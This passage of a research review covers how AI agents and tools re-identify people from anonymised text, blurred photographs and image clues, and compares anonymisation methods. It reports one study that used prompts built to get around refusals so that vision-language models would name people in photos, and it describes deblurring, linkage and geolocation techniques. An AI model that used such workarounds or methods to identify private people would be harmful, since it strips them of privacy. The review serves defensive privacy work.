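About 97% of the participants found at least one mistake in their dossier. Antipov reports that a closer check of 20 dossiers found about 3% of the statements to be false. In one case, the agent mistook the family cat, which had a Facebook page, for the volunteer's sister. In another, it wrongly suggested that someone had exaggerated their professional achievements. 爱范儿 adds that participants thought 13% of the false statements they assessed could do serious harm.

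### Naming the wrong person

Naming the wrong person is worse, because everything in the text is then attributed to somebody who didn't write it. Suppose an agent links Nora's post to another children's nurse in Alder Falls, who is married to a man. Someone who trusts the result may conclude that this nurse is secretly in a relationship with a woman. To clear herself, she has to prove that she didn't write an anonymous post, and only Nora could settle the matter, by identifying herself.

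People were naming the wrong person online before AI agents existed. In 2013, Reddit users looking for the Boston Marathon bombers wrongly suspected a missing student, and strangers harassed his family. In 2015, the BBC reported that innocent people had been smeared when the hacker group Anonymous published the names of alleged Ku Klux Klan members. *Social-HUMINT* (2026), a paper on how much social media exposes about people, cites the Anonymous case.

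Agents can make such mistakes in far greater numbers. A program that names 100,000 people with 99% precision names 1,000 of them wrongly, and the reasons it lists for the wrong names look as convincing as those for the right ones. Agents also don't reliably decline to name someone when they are unsure. Wen and Li looked at cases in which the right person was in the search results but the agent settled on someone else. In 81.6% of these cases, the agent named a specific wrong person.

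As in the tests by Desai and colleagues, the same confidence rating corresponded to different levels of accuracy in different models. When DeepSeek-V4 Flash had web search, 99% of the names it rated "very high" were right, compared with 55% without search. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 97% of the "very high" names were right but only 44% of the "high" ones, so a user who accepted both would misidentify many people.

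Some defences can make wrongful identification more likely. If a publisher changes Nora's twelve years of nursing to four, the post no longer fits her, but it may fit a colleague who qualified four years ago. Wen and Li therefore argue that tests of a defence should count wrong identifications as well as correct ones.

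## How well text anonymisation tools reduce the risk

Developers usually test an anonymisation tool on documents in which people have marked every name, date and other identifier, and score it by recall, the share of marked passages it removes. Recall is fine for counting missed phone numbers, but it gives every passage equal weight, regardless of how much it could help someone identify a person.

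Suppose a text mentions its author's sex ten times and her date of birth once. A tool that removes only the mentions of her sex scores 91%, because it catches 10 of the 11 mentions, but removing only her date of birth would protect her far better despite scoring 9%. The ten mentions of her sex reveal one bit of information in total, since repeating it adds nothing new. Her date of birth reveals about 15 bits, enough to narrow 340 million Americans to about 12,000.

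Removing half of the clues can also fail to reduce the risk. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who writes that they were nine when the first iPhone came out and that they are 25 now. Either remark reveals their age, so a tool that removes only one has a recall of 50% but doesn't hide the age.

### A test built on census records

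RAT-Bench, which Krčo and colleagues published in February 2026, measures the risk that remains after a tool has processed a text. It starts from the records of 100 people in a US census survey. Each record supplies nine indirect identifiers: state, sex, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship. The researchers invented six direct identifiers for each record: a name, home address, email address, phone number, social security number and credit card number. The home addresses belong to restaurants, so no text points to a real person's house.

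Most texts in RAT-Bench contain five indirect identifiers and one direct identifier. The team chose people whom the five indirect identifiers alone would single out with more than 90% probability. RAT-Bench therefore tests hard cases, and its scores shouldn't be read as the risk for an average document.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, turned the records into transcripts of medical appointments, chatbot conversations and meetings, at three levels of difficulty:

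- Plain: the speaker states the fact in its standard form, such as "I am divorced."
- Unusual: the fact is still there, but in slang, spelled out or broken up, like a phone number with an "euhm" in the middle.
- Implied: the speaker only hints at the fact. Someone who takes the BART train to work probably lives in California. These texts contain no direct identifiers, since people don't hint at their phone numbers.

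After a tool has processed a transcript, the researchers use GPT-4.1 as the attacker to guess each fact. The attack succeeds if it gets a direct identifier right. Otherwise, the researchers use Rocher's measure to calculate the chance that a match on the correctly guessed indirect identifiers would be the right person. The attack succeeds if that chance is above 0.2, which is the chance of picking the right person at random from a group of five. The researchers don't search for actual people, so "success" means that the text still contains enough information to single someone out.

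### What ordinary tools leave behind

The results for three well-known tools, and the average for all twelve that the team compared, were:

| Tool | Plain | Unusual | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anonymisation | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 with a redaction prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Average of twelve tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

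When people stated their details plainly, most tools caught the direct identifiers, and the remaining risk came mainly from facts like occupation and marital status. When people gave their details in unusual forms, many tools based on named-entity recognition (NER) missed the direct identifiers too. For example, Azure left in a name that the speaker had spelled out letter by letter. GliNER missed a name even in plain text, masking it where the man introduced himself but not where the chatbot repeated it.

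Implied facts look safest in the table only because the attacker often couldn't work them out from the original text either. The tools lowered the attacker's success by just four points on average. One tool, UniNER, scored 37%, which is worse than no anonymisation, but this is probably noise. With 100 texts per level, a difference of a few points between two tools means little.

Azure leads partly because it deletes so much. In one transcript it masked "two weeks" and the speaker label "Target", and it turned "honestly" into "h\*\*\*stly" because the word contains "one". Krčo and colleagues measured such damage with BLEU, which compares runs of words in the new text with those in the original and is 1 for identical texts. GPT-4.1 scored much better than Azure on BLEU, but the two were almost equal on ROUGE, another measure of overlap (0.923 and 0.928). Whether GPT-4.1 damages the text less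 therefore depends on the measure.

Longer texts are harder to protect because they contain more facts. The attacker's success rate reached 60% on texts anonymised with Presidio that had contained nine plainly stated indirect identifiers and no direct ones. When the nine identifiers took unusual forms, the rate was above 60% for all four tools in that test.

### Other languages

The team also tried 50 plain texts in Spanish and 50 in Chinese. After Presidio had processed the texts, the attacker succeeded on 88% of the Spanish ones and 86% of the Chinese ones, compared with 48% in English, even though the team had set Presidio to the right language. Azure and GPT-4.1 did about as well as they had in English.

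Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, extended RAT-Bench to Malaysia in November 2026. They added local identifiers such as national identity card and pension fund numbers, and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the texts and attack them. These are the attacker's success rates, with the BLEU scores of the anonymised texts:

| Tool | English, plain | English, unusual | BLEU | Malay, plain | Malay, unusual | BLEU |
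|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anonymisation | 100% | 91% | 1.00 | 100% | 96% | 1.00 |
| Presidio | 40% | 50% | 0.82 | 52% | 28% | 0.17 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 18% | 59% | 0.94 | 42% | 83% | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with Anthropic's prompt | 21% | 24% | 0.94 | 20% | 37% | 0.92 |

Presidio limited the attacker's success rate on unusual Malay texts to 28%, but little of the original wording survived (a BLEU score of 0.17). OpenAI's filter left the text almost intact, including many of the identifiers. All the tools ran with their default settings, so a version of Presidio adapted to Malaysia might do better.

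The Malaysian results for implied facts are weaker evidence. At first the attacker succeeded on only 5% of the English texts, so the researchers strengthened the clues by hand in 61 of the 100, which raised the rate to 35%. They left the implied Malay texts out of the comparison because the attacker succeeded on only 7% of the originals.

### Guessing and rewriting in a loop

Masking tools look for types of strings, whereas an attacker looks for anything that helps a guess. Staab and colleagues therefore built an anonymiser around the attack itself, which they call adversarial anonymisation:

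1. A language model reads the text, guesses each attribute on a list, such as age or location, and explains which words led to the guess.
2. A second model reads the text and the explanations, then removes those cues or makes them vaguer.
3. The first model tries again on the new text. The loop ends when it can't infer any attribute on the list, or after a fixed number of rounds.

In one example, the first round of anonymisation removed direct references to the writer's sex. The model then based its guess on subtler wording, which the second round changed.

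They tested the loop on 426 of the Reddit profiles from their earlier study. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the attributes from the original comments, 66.3% after masking with Azure, and 41.6% after five rounds of the loop. When the rewriting model worked without the explanations, five rounds protected the commenters less than two rounds with them.

The loop was best at hiding specific facts. After three rounds, the attacker's accuracy on cities was 1.3%, compared with 24.6% on text anonymised by Azure, but its accuracy on countries was still 46.1%. Some correct guesses rested on stereotypes. If someone asks which shade of lipstick to wear, a model will guess that the author is a woman even after the loop removes every mention of her sex, and the loop can't prevent that without changing what the text is about.

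Fifty participants who rated samples from the first three rounds also preferred the rewritten texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loop averaged 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for preservation of meaning, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for Azure. The loop's score for meaning fell with each round, however, from 0.79 after the first to 0.73 after the second and 0.67 after the third.

RAT-Bench shows how much the loop depends on its list of attributes. Krčo and colleagues ran it with GPT-4.1 and four different lists:

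| List given to the loop | Plain | Unusual | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 identifiers in the test | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| The same 15 and ten others | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| A random five of the 15 | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| Presidio's standard list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

The loop beat every other tool on plain texts by a wide margin when it had the right list of attributes, but with Presidio's list it was no better than ordinary masking and far more expensive. Adding ten unnecessary attributes did little harm, so a publisher who is unsure should probably list too many rather than too few. Even a long list will miss some facts in a forum, though. For example, a loop that used the eight attributes from the Reddit test, which leave out ethnicity, might keep the mention of Nora's Armenian-speaking grandmother in the post.

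The test behind the 2% figure also favoured the anonymiser, because GPT-4.1 was both the anonymiser and the attacker. The loop had already revised the text against the same model that was used to test it. A different attacker might find other clues.

### Replacing the truth with something false

In *IncogniText*, Frikha, Walha and colleagues (2024) changed the goal of the loop to misleading the guessing model. Their program picks a false value for an attribute, such as a low income for someone with a middle income, and adds hints to the text that point to it. It stops as soon as the model guesses the attribute wrong, which took 1.3 rounds on average.

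On 525 synthetic conversations, IncogniText cut the attacker's accuracy from 71.2% to 7.2%. Staab's loop, which the IncogniText team ran itself, cut it only to 43.2%. On 196 real Reddit posts, the attacker's accuracy was 73.0% on the originals, 12.8% after IncogniText and 40.8% after the loop.

The 7.2% figure has the same weakness as the 2% in RAT-Bench, because one small model, Phi-3-small, did both the rewriting and the final attack. When other models did the rewriting, the attacker's accuracy was 13.5% to 15.4%, which is probably a fairer estimate and still very low. False details also worked against agents with web search in Wen and Li's test.

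A language model scored the utility of the anonymised synthetic conversations at 92.2 out of 100 for IncogniText and 98.8 for the loop. IncogniText scored lower because the model counted its false hints as made-up content. Frikha and colleagues reply that the text's writer wants those hints there. That is a good defence for someone about to post under a pseudonym, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs to know what people in a dataset really earn.

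### Keeping what the data is for

A rewritten post can read well and keep most of its words, yet lose the one fact that a study needs, so similarity to the original is a poor measure of whether a text is still useful. Yang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024), in *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models*, therefore gave their program, RUPTA, both the information to hide in each text and the task the text must still serve.

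One component of RUPTA lists several guesses at the secret, such as the person's name. Another estimates how well the text still serves its purpose, which in the tests was classifying the person's occupation. A third edits the text until the right answer is no longer among the guesses, then tries to restore useful detail without making the answer reappear there.

The researchers compared the methods, mostly using GPT-4, on biographies of celebrities and on Reddit comments:

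| Method | Celebrities identified | Occupation classified correctly | Reddit attributes inferred | Occupation classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anonymisation | 100% | 99.6% | 49.8% | 58.5% |
| Azure | 78.2% | 92.5% | 45.9% | 57.0% |
| Staab's loop | 52.9% | 92.0% | 35.4% | 21.3% |
| IncogniText | 58.1% | 88.3% | 37.6% | 13.5% |
| RUPTA | 52.7% | 96.0% | 35.8% | 35.8% |

RUPTA protected people about as well as Staab's loop and kept more of their occupations recognisable, although an occupation is also a clue to someone's identity. Three people rated 100 of the biographies and found that RUPTA preserved slightly more of the meaning, scoring it 3.96 out of 5 against 3.78. But the model still identified half of the celebrities, and the Reddit comments became much less useful for classifying occupations.

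RUPTA also requires its user to specify in advance what the data will be used for. This suits a company with one task in mind, but someone who publishes a dataset for anyone to use can't list every purpose.

### Finding the risky details first

AURA, which Li and colleagues at Northeastern University released in May 2026, tailors the list of attributes to each person. A model with web search reads each interview and adds its own suggestions to the usual eight attributes, such as an unusual research project for one person or a rare career path for another. Staab's loop then rewrites the interview. AURA compares the result with the original and uses the passages that changed as blanks.

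Next, a model writes several sets of replacements for the blanks and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. AURA keeps the set that leaks least, and breaks ties by choosing the set that loses the least useful content. Because finding risky passages is separate from replacing them, a person could also take the list of passages and fill in the blanks by hand.

The team tested AURA on 53 of Anthropic's interviews, all of which an agent had already linked to a particular person or a few people. Three models with web search then tried to identify the interviewees again. To measure usefulness, the researchers paired facts about each interviewee's background with things the interviewee had said, and counted how many of the 4,758 pairs a model could still recover:

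| Method | Re-identified, out of 53 | Pairs recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Staab's loop | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with the eight standard attributes | 8–14 | 72.7% |
| AURA with extra attributes for each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Word-level noise, weakest setting | 4–10 | 59.3% |
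| Word-level noise, strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

With the eight standard attributes, AURA protected privacy about as well as Staab's loop. The improvement in privacy came from the longer list of attributes, which agrees with the RAT-Bench results. AURA's two-part method kept more content than the loop, but given the margin of error, the difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to 12.7 points.

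The detailed instructions for a single rewrite specified what the model should preserve as well as what it should hide. They kept more content than the short instructions but led to about twice as many re-identifications. The strongest noise setting stopped every attack, but only because it removed all the content worth studying.

These 53 people were unusually easy to find, so the counts are better for comparing methods than for estimating the risk to an ordinary interviewee.

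### A favourable result for clinical letters

Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues report much better results on German medical text in *The Text Beside the Image*, a preprint of September 2026. They combined 13 detectors and replaced everything that any of them flagged. In a 2026 newsletter article with the same title, Maier concludes that with enough detectors, "pseudonymising clinical free text has become very safe".

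In 400 hospital discharge letters, the detectors missed only one of 2,800 mentions of a person, but they also altered 13% of the ordinary words and other tokens.

The researchers then tried three attacks. The first matched the most common false names to the most common real ones, using a public list of name frequencies. It identified nobody. The second tried to link mentions of the same person in different documents by comparing the words around them. On the letters, it succeeded for 0.71% of 138 queries, or about one, which is no better than chance. In the third, a language model tried to pick a person's real name from ten candidates. It was right 8.5% of the time when the letters contained false names and 12% when they contained placeholders, compared with 10% for random guessing.

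The linkage result is weak evidence of how well anonymisation protects patients, because the attack succeeded for only 2.73% of queries even on the original letters. Most patients appeared in a single document, and discharge letters are worded similarly. The researchers had also inserted substitute names for the test, because the real ones had already been removed from the hospital data.

The researchers tested the second attack more fairly on about 58,600 emails from the energy company Enron. It linked 72% of the original mentions to the right person. After replacement it linked only 0.93%, or 3.94% when the attacker could train on examples, compared with 0.03% by chance. In these emails, the detectors altered 38% of the ordinary tokens. When the researchers required two detectors to agree before replacing anything, the number of names left in the emails rose from 152 to 1,816 and the basic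 attack succeeded five times as often. Maier therefore advises publishers to spend their money on finding more identifiers rather than on inventing better false names.

That is sound advice for direct identifiers, and hospitals should probably follow it. However, none of the attacks used the details of a patient's life in a letter, either to search the web for a matching accident or career or to infer attributes. The method also leaves dates unchanged, so a colleague who remembers when someone was in hospital could still recognise the letter. "Very safe" holds for attacks that rely on names and repeated wording, but RAT-Bench and AURA show much worse results because they measured attacks that rely on the facts in a text.

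The German team also measured how much the replacements reduced the data's usefulness. A program that sorts passages into sections lost more accuracy with false names than with placeholders (7.2 points against 3.8). A name-detection program needs the false names, because it doesn't recognise a placeholder as a person. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of five clinical tasks in which the losses also varied by task.

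### Privacy, meaning and cost in one post

Nora's post shows what a publisher has to choose between. A loop that hides her town, job, relationships and ethnicity might turn it into this invented version:

> Looking for someone to repair our porch steps, photo attached. I work in healthcare and I'm no use with a hammer, and my partner is worse. Please call [PHONE] after six. If a relative picks up, just say my name. Thanks, [NAME]

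The anonymised text reads naturally and gives a stranger little to search for. It is just as useful as the original for studying which repairs people ask for. But it no longer includes the town or the family's language, so it can't help someone studying where carpenters are scarce or a linguist interested in families who speak Armenian at home.

The publisher could restore some of the facts. By the earlier figures for Nora, the town and "children's nurse" together fit about 90 people, so a random guess among them would be right about 1% of the time. The town and the grandmother's Armenian fit about 4,500 people, which makes Nora much harder to find but still reveals her probable ethnicity. Restoring the town, the job, the twelve years and the Armenian brings the chance of a correct guess back to 80%.

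Other methods would change the same sentence in other ways:

| Method | "I've been a children's nurse for twelve years" becomes | Effect on a study of nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | (unchanged) | None |
| Vaguer wording | "I work in healthcare" | Can't tell nurses from other staff |
| False values | "I've been a bookkeeper for four years" | Counts Nora in the wrong profession |
| Summary of the post | (omitted) | Loses Nora entirely |

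Summarising is the safest of these methods. When Krčo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reduce each transcript to at most two sentences without names or places, the attacker succeeded on 4% of the plain and unusual texts and 1% of the implied ones. A dataset of such summaries would show what people post about, but not how they write or what their lives are like.

The prices also differ greatly. NER took 13 milliseconds per résumé, and at that rate one processor could mask a million posts in under four hours. Staab and colleagues put the cost of their GPT-4 loop at up to 3.5 cents per comment per round, so five rounds on a million posts would cost up to $175,000. Open models came close to GPT-4's results for less money, and a publisher can run them on its own machines, so Nora's original post never has to be sent elsewhere.

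## What face blurring leaves in image datasets

A publisher who rewrites Nora's post still has to deal with her photograph. For large collections, software blurs the faces in two steps. A face detector draws a box around anything it takes for a face, gives the box a confidence score, and drops boxes that score too low. A second program then replaces each pixel inside the remaining boxes with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

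published image = original outside the boxes + blurred copy inside them

If the detector misses Nora's face, the published photograph shows it unchanged.

The best-documented example is CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images that *DataComp* (2023) introduced for research on training data. CommonPool is distributed as a list of each image's web address, its caption and the coordinates of a box around any face. Users run a script that downloads the images and blurs the faces by default. They can switch the blurring off, and the web addresses lead to the unblurred originals either way. The coordinates would also help anyone who wanted to cut out the faces and collect them.

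### Faces that the detector misses

The DataComp team used a free face detector called SCRFD and shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels to save computing time. The team checked 3,293 random images by hand. SCRFD found every face in 90.5% of those with clearly visible faces, compared with 93.8% for Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition.

Even a small miss rate leaves many faces visible in a collection this large. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited a random sample of 12.8 million CommonPool entries. They ran Rekognition on 100,000 of the images and found 1,445 in which it detected a face but SCRFD detected none. They looked at those images and found that 854 showed real human faces. The rest were drawings or false alarms.

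A rate of 854 in 100,000 comes to about 109 million images in the full collection, with a 95% confidence interval of 100 to 119 million. The true number is probably higher, because this count leaves out faces that both detectors missed and images in which SCRFD found only some of the faces.

Most of the missed faces had bounding boxes smaller than 20 by 20 pixels, and many of those would be hard to recognise, but others were clear. Of the 854 images, 52 came with a name and 155 with a location, and 48 showed a child.

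The missed faces were also darker on average than the ones SCRFD detected. This could reflect poor lighting, darker skin or both, and the audit can't distinguish between these causes. The DataComp team had found no difference between racial groups when it ran SCRFD on FairFace, a set of labelled face photographs, but the faces in those photographs are centred, which makes them easy to detect.

### Names and documents beside the face

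Blurring a face achieves little if the caption includes the person's name. In their sample, Hong and colleagues found 142 entries that linked a full name to a sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity. Of these, 139 showed a face, and the SCRFD face detector had marked only 119 for blurring. Some of the entries came from news articles, whose subjects had presumably agreed to be interviewed but not to appear in a training set.

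Images can also contain text. To find résumés, the researchers extracted the text from every image and searched it for words such as "resume" and "cover letter". Of the 3,770 candidates this produced, 805 were legible résumés or cover letters that were not obviously fake. For 168 of them, the researchers found an online profile or news page with the same name and at least three matching details. Scaling up from the sample gives an estimate of about 168,000 such images in CommonPool, with an interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The audit's headline figure of "at least 136,000" is the lower end of that interval. Most of the 168 included contact details, and some documents in the sample disclosed a disability or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

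The audit's largest counts come from Presidio and are its least reliable. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text inside 3.3 million images, and email addresses in about 16,000 captions and 3,000 images. The researchers found that many of these detections were false positives, because Presidio sometimes labels random strings of digits as identity numbers. The estimates for faces and résumés are more reliable because people confirmed each case.

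CommonPool's builders don't appear to have filtered email addresses or phone numbers. Their published cleaning steps remove sexual and toxic material, remove near-copies of test images, and blur faces. Hong and colleagues confirm that the builders ran no tool to remove strings such as email addresses and social security numbers. FineWeb2 does more masking of its text, since it at least replaces email addresses.

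The download script also saves the data that cameras attach to photographs. About 102,000 images in the sample had location tags. In a subsample of 5,000, 28.6% of the tags gave exact coordinates, and about 6% of those images also carried a full name. Exact coordinates show where a photograph was taken without anyone having to work it out from the background.

Taking an image off the web removes only part of its dataset entry. By April 2025, 21.4% of the sample's image links had stopped working, but their captions were still in the list.

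Scanned documents can also expose personal data, even without faces. Larson, Cornehl Lima and colleagues (2024), in *De-Identification of Sensitive Personal Data in Datasets Derived from IIT-CDIP*, inspected five datasets of documents that tobacco companies had released after lawsuits. Among 417,738 documents, they found 16,396 with sensitive personal data, including 2,428 with social security numbers. Automatic tools would have missed much of this data. Four well-known tools had no detector for seven of the eleven kinds of information, such as birthplace and home address. Presidio flagged 97% of the documents with social security numbers, while Azure flagged only 70%.

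### Recognising a face through the blur

In 2016 Richard McPherson, Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov trained neural networks to recognise faces that were blurred or pixelated. The networks only had to learn which obscured patterns belonged to which person, so they didn't need to restore the face.

Ordinary face recognition software can now match many blurred faces without special training. *FDeID-Toolbox* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) compares 17 ways of disguising faces. It tests whether recognition systems can tell if two photographs show the same person, a task on which guessing scores about 50%. The table gives the results for one system, AdaFace, on AgeDB, a set of photographs of people at different ages. The last column is the share of same-person pairs that AdaFace matched while wrongly matching one in 1,000 pairs of strangers.

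| Treatment of the face | Correct decisions | True matches found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 93.6% |
| Weaker blur | 95.8% | 83.0% |
| Stronger blur | 89.8% | 30.8% |
| Black mask | 57.3% | 0.6% |
| Average of five similar faces | 57.2% | 0.5% |
| Synthetic face (CIAGAN) | 62.4% | 2.0% |

On another set of web photographs, the weaker blur made almost no difference to a system called ArcFace, which was correct in 99.22% of its decisions with the blur and 99.25% without it.

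These tests are easier than identifying a stranger because the attacker already has a clear photograph of the right person to compare, and the disguised face is large enough to align. At a rate of one false match per 1,000 pairs, a search through photographs of a million people would return about 1,000 wrong matches. The results are more worrying when the attacker has a short list of candidates, such as the staff of Nora's hospital.

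Blur is weak because it spreads information instead of deleting it. Each blurred pixel is a known mixture of original pixels, so a blurred face gives roughly as many equations as unknown values. Rounding makes those equations less exact, but Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Privacy Blur* that this often doesn't protect the face. Their program blurs a guess at the original image in the same way and adjusts the guess until the result nearly matches the published blur. It approximately reversed the blurring done by widely used image software.

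Their attack assumes the attacker knows the exact blurring program, its settings and the blurred area. This is a strong assumption in general, but reasonable for a dataset like CommonPool, whose blurring code is public.

Pixelation discards more detail than blurring. Dividing a face of 160 by 160 pixels into 64 blocks and keeping only the average colour of each reduces 25,600 pixels to 64 colours, and many different faces would give the same result. Mahloujifar and colleagues found that sufficiently coarse pixelation couldn't be reliably reversed. An attacker may still be able to identify a pixelated image when there are only a few known options, such as the ten digits. Covering a face with a solid black box leaves nothing of it to recover.

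### Identifying someone without the face

Even a perfect mask covers only the face. *Privacy Blur* gives the example of a footballer whose face is hidden but whose team and shirt number are visible. According to CommonPool's datasheet, distinctive clothing could also identify celebrities and athletes.

Private people can be recognisable too if an attacker has other photographs of them. In 2016 Seong Joon Oh and colleagues built a system that recognised people in personal photo collections from their heads, bodies and surroundings. A handful of labelled photographs of someone was enough to put their privacy at risk, even when faces were obscured. Clothes are most useful for linking photographs from the same day, while hair and build can link photographs taken months apart. If the clinic's website had a captioned photograph of Nora in the same coat she wears in the porch photograph, a program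 could link the two without seeing her face in either.

Some newer face-blurring methods have the same limit. DeepBlur, for example, alters a face inside an image-generating model instead of averaging its pixels, but according to *Bit-ViP* (2026), it does not protect other details such as gender, race, location and clothes.

### What models learn from blurred photographs

CommonPool's main purpose is to train models similar to OpenAI's CLIP, which score how well a caption fits an image. To see what such a model had learned about people, the DataComp team showed it ordinary, unblurred face photographs and had it choose between labels. The best model trained only on images from the blurred collection scored as follows:

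| Label | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (two options) | 91.7% | 93.8% |
| Race (white or non-white) | 86.4% | 86.2% |
| Age (nine bands) | 34.3% | 39.5% |

The gender results are far above chance, but the race result on FairFace is much weaker evidence than its score suggests. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) describes FairFace as having seven race groups, with an emphasis on balance. If the groups were equal in size, a program that always answered "non-white" would score 85.7%. UTKFace provides better evidence because roughly two in five of its faces are labelled white, so the same program would score only about 60%.

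*DataComp* suggests three reasons why blurring didn't prevent this: the detector missed some faces, clues remained outside the blurred boxes, and skin colour gave a signal. Blurring keeps a face's average colour, so the last explanation is plausible even where every face was blurred. The test can't show which reason mattered most. It also doesn't measure how well anyone could infer race or gender from a blurred photograph, since the test photographs were unblurred.

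Models can also retain names. Webster and Furon (2025), in *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, tested whether CLIP-type models could be used to name people in photographs. For each person, their program used a model to find which of about a million names best matched the pictures. The program accepted the most frequent match only if it was well ahead of the runner-up, much as Narayanan and Shmatikov had done with film ratings.

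The test covered about 8,000 people, with several hundred photographs of each on average. Using the larger of two models trained on DataComp's blurred images, the program named 16% of the people at 99.5% precision and 30% at 95% precision. With only ten photographs per person, it named 5% and 25%. Using the most exposed model, which was trained on a different, unblurred dataset, it named 33% and 47% with all the photographs.

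Webster and Furon then changed the photographs to find out which parts the models were using. The table shows the share of people named at 95% precision by a model trained on unblurred images and by the smaller DataComp model:

| Photograph shown to the model | Trained on unblurred faces | Trained on blurred faces |
|---|---|---|
| Head and a little around it | 44.8% | 36.3% |
| Face only | 25.9% | 2.1% |
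| Face heavily blurred | 0.03% | 0.25% |

The DataComp model needed more than the face to match people, but it made almost no matches without the face. Webster and Furon conclude that the blur used in training was probably too weak. The blurring may also have missed some faces, so that the model learned those people from unblurred photographs. The last row is encouraging for publishers, because heavy blurring stopped nearly all of the matches. However, the heavily blurred photographs were close crops of heads, so they contained little of the clothing, body or background that could identify someone in a full picture.

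The names of about 7,000 of the 8,000 people also appeared more than ten times each in the captions of another web dataset. A model can learn to connect Nora's face with her name only if its training data includes both, and a single captioned photograph would probably not be enough.

General vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can also retain identities. Webster and Furon gave several of them one photograph each of 4,000 people, using prompts designed to get around refusals. The right name was among GPT-4o's guesses for 52.5% of the people and among Gemini 1.5 Pro's for 33.5%. Many of the other names were invented. After a CLIP model checked the guesses, 22% of the people could be named at 95% precision with GPT-4o and 19% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence of what current ones would do.

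### Masks and replacement faces

Blurring is popular partly because it reduces accuracy so little. The DataComp team selected images by two methods and trained models on each set with and without blurring. Blurring lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, from 20.9% to 19.6% with one selection method and from 28.7% to 28.2% with the other. Average scores across 38 tasks fell by 0.3 percentage points with both methods. Blurring would do more harm to a model that generates pictures of people, because the model would learn to draw blurred faces.

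Solid masks protect faces better, and the loss of accuracy seems acceptable for many purposes. In an earlier study of ImageNet, Kaiyu Yang and colleagues found that blurring or covering faces lowered overall accuracy by no more than about one percentage point. Such a small drop makes sense for a test that is mostly about animals and objects. Mahloujifar and colleagues found that black boxes hurt performance most when a model had to estimate people's poses. Coarse pixelation lost little accuracy compared with blurring on most tasks, so it is probably the better default for a publisher who doesn't want black boxes.

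Pixelation may also protect people more evenly than blurring. *Fairly Private* (2023) found that protection from face obfuscation varied with race and gender, and that the gap was smaller with pixelation. The dataset was unbalanced, so it is hard to tell where the gap came from.

Another option is to replace each face with a different one. An older method, k-Same, applies k-anonymity to photographs by averaging each face with similar ones, so that in theory a recognition system can pick the right person at most one time in k. Newer programs generate a realistic face and blend it into the picture. In 2023 Håkon Hukkelås and Frank Lindseth reported that training on images with such faces only minimally reduced the accuracy of models that detect people, outline them and estimate their poses. Traditional methods reduced accuracy more, especially when they covered whole bodies.

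Larson and colleagues tried the same approach on text in scanned résumés, replacing real details with invented ones in a similar typeface. They then used CLIP to compare 445 altered résumés with the originals. Black boxes changed the résumés most. Invented details kept the résumé closer to the original than white boxes did in 61.6% of cases, and white boxes kept it closer in 28.3%. CLIP similarity is only a rough guide to how useful the altered résumés are for training.

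Replacement faces can hide who someone is while still showing sensitive attributes, often by design. Wei and colleagues describe the goal as removing identity while keeping useful traits such as age, gender and expression, and their toolbox also scores how well each method preserves ethnicity. If a program replaced Nora's face with another woman's, recognition software probably wouldn't identify her, but the picture would still show a woman, which makes "my wife" revealing.

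## Location and private life inferred from photographs

Both the image file and the picture itself can reveal where a photograph was taken. Many phones save coordinates in the file, often accurate to a few metres. A publisher can delete these without changing the picture, although CommonPool's download script keeps them. The picture may also show street signs, trees, road markings and house styles, which differ from place to place and can't be removed without altering what the photograph shows. Vision-language models (VLMs) can use these visual cues to locate many ordinary photographs, and they also guess people's jobs, incomes and relationships from the picture.

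### From a porch to a street

*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao et al., 2026) describes GeoTrace, a program that makes a vision-language model locate a photograph in two stages. The model first lists the visible cues, with a confidence score for each, without yet guessing the place. It then proposes a country, state, city, neighbourhood and finally street, searching the web at each level to check its guess against the cues. If the evidence supports nothing narrower than a city, the model should stop there.

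One test photograph showed a shopping street with signs for Sephora, Blue Nile and Pinstripes. All three are chains, but the model found a development in Austin, Texas, with branches of all three. As with the facts about Nora, details that were common individually formed a rare combination.

Suppose Nora's photograph shows white clapboard, maple trees, a road with a yellow center line and the last four letters of a street sign. The first three details suggest the northeastern United States but not a particular town. Hundreds of American streets may have names that end in those four letters, but Alder Falls, the town named in the masked post, may have only two. Anyone who has both the text and the photograph can therefore skip most of the search. A publisher who checks them separately could miss this.

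Shi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For photographs the model placed within 1 km of the right spot, signs appeared in its reasoning 69% of the time and small pieces of infrastructure 66% of the time. When it found only the right region, it relied more on vegetation, climate and the type of landscape.

### How close the guesses come

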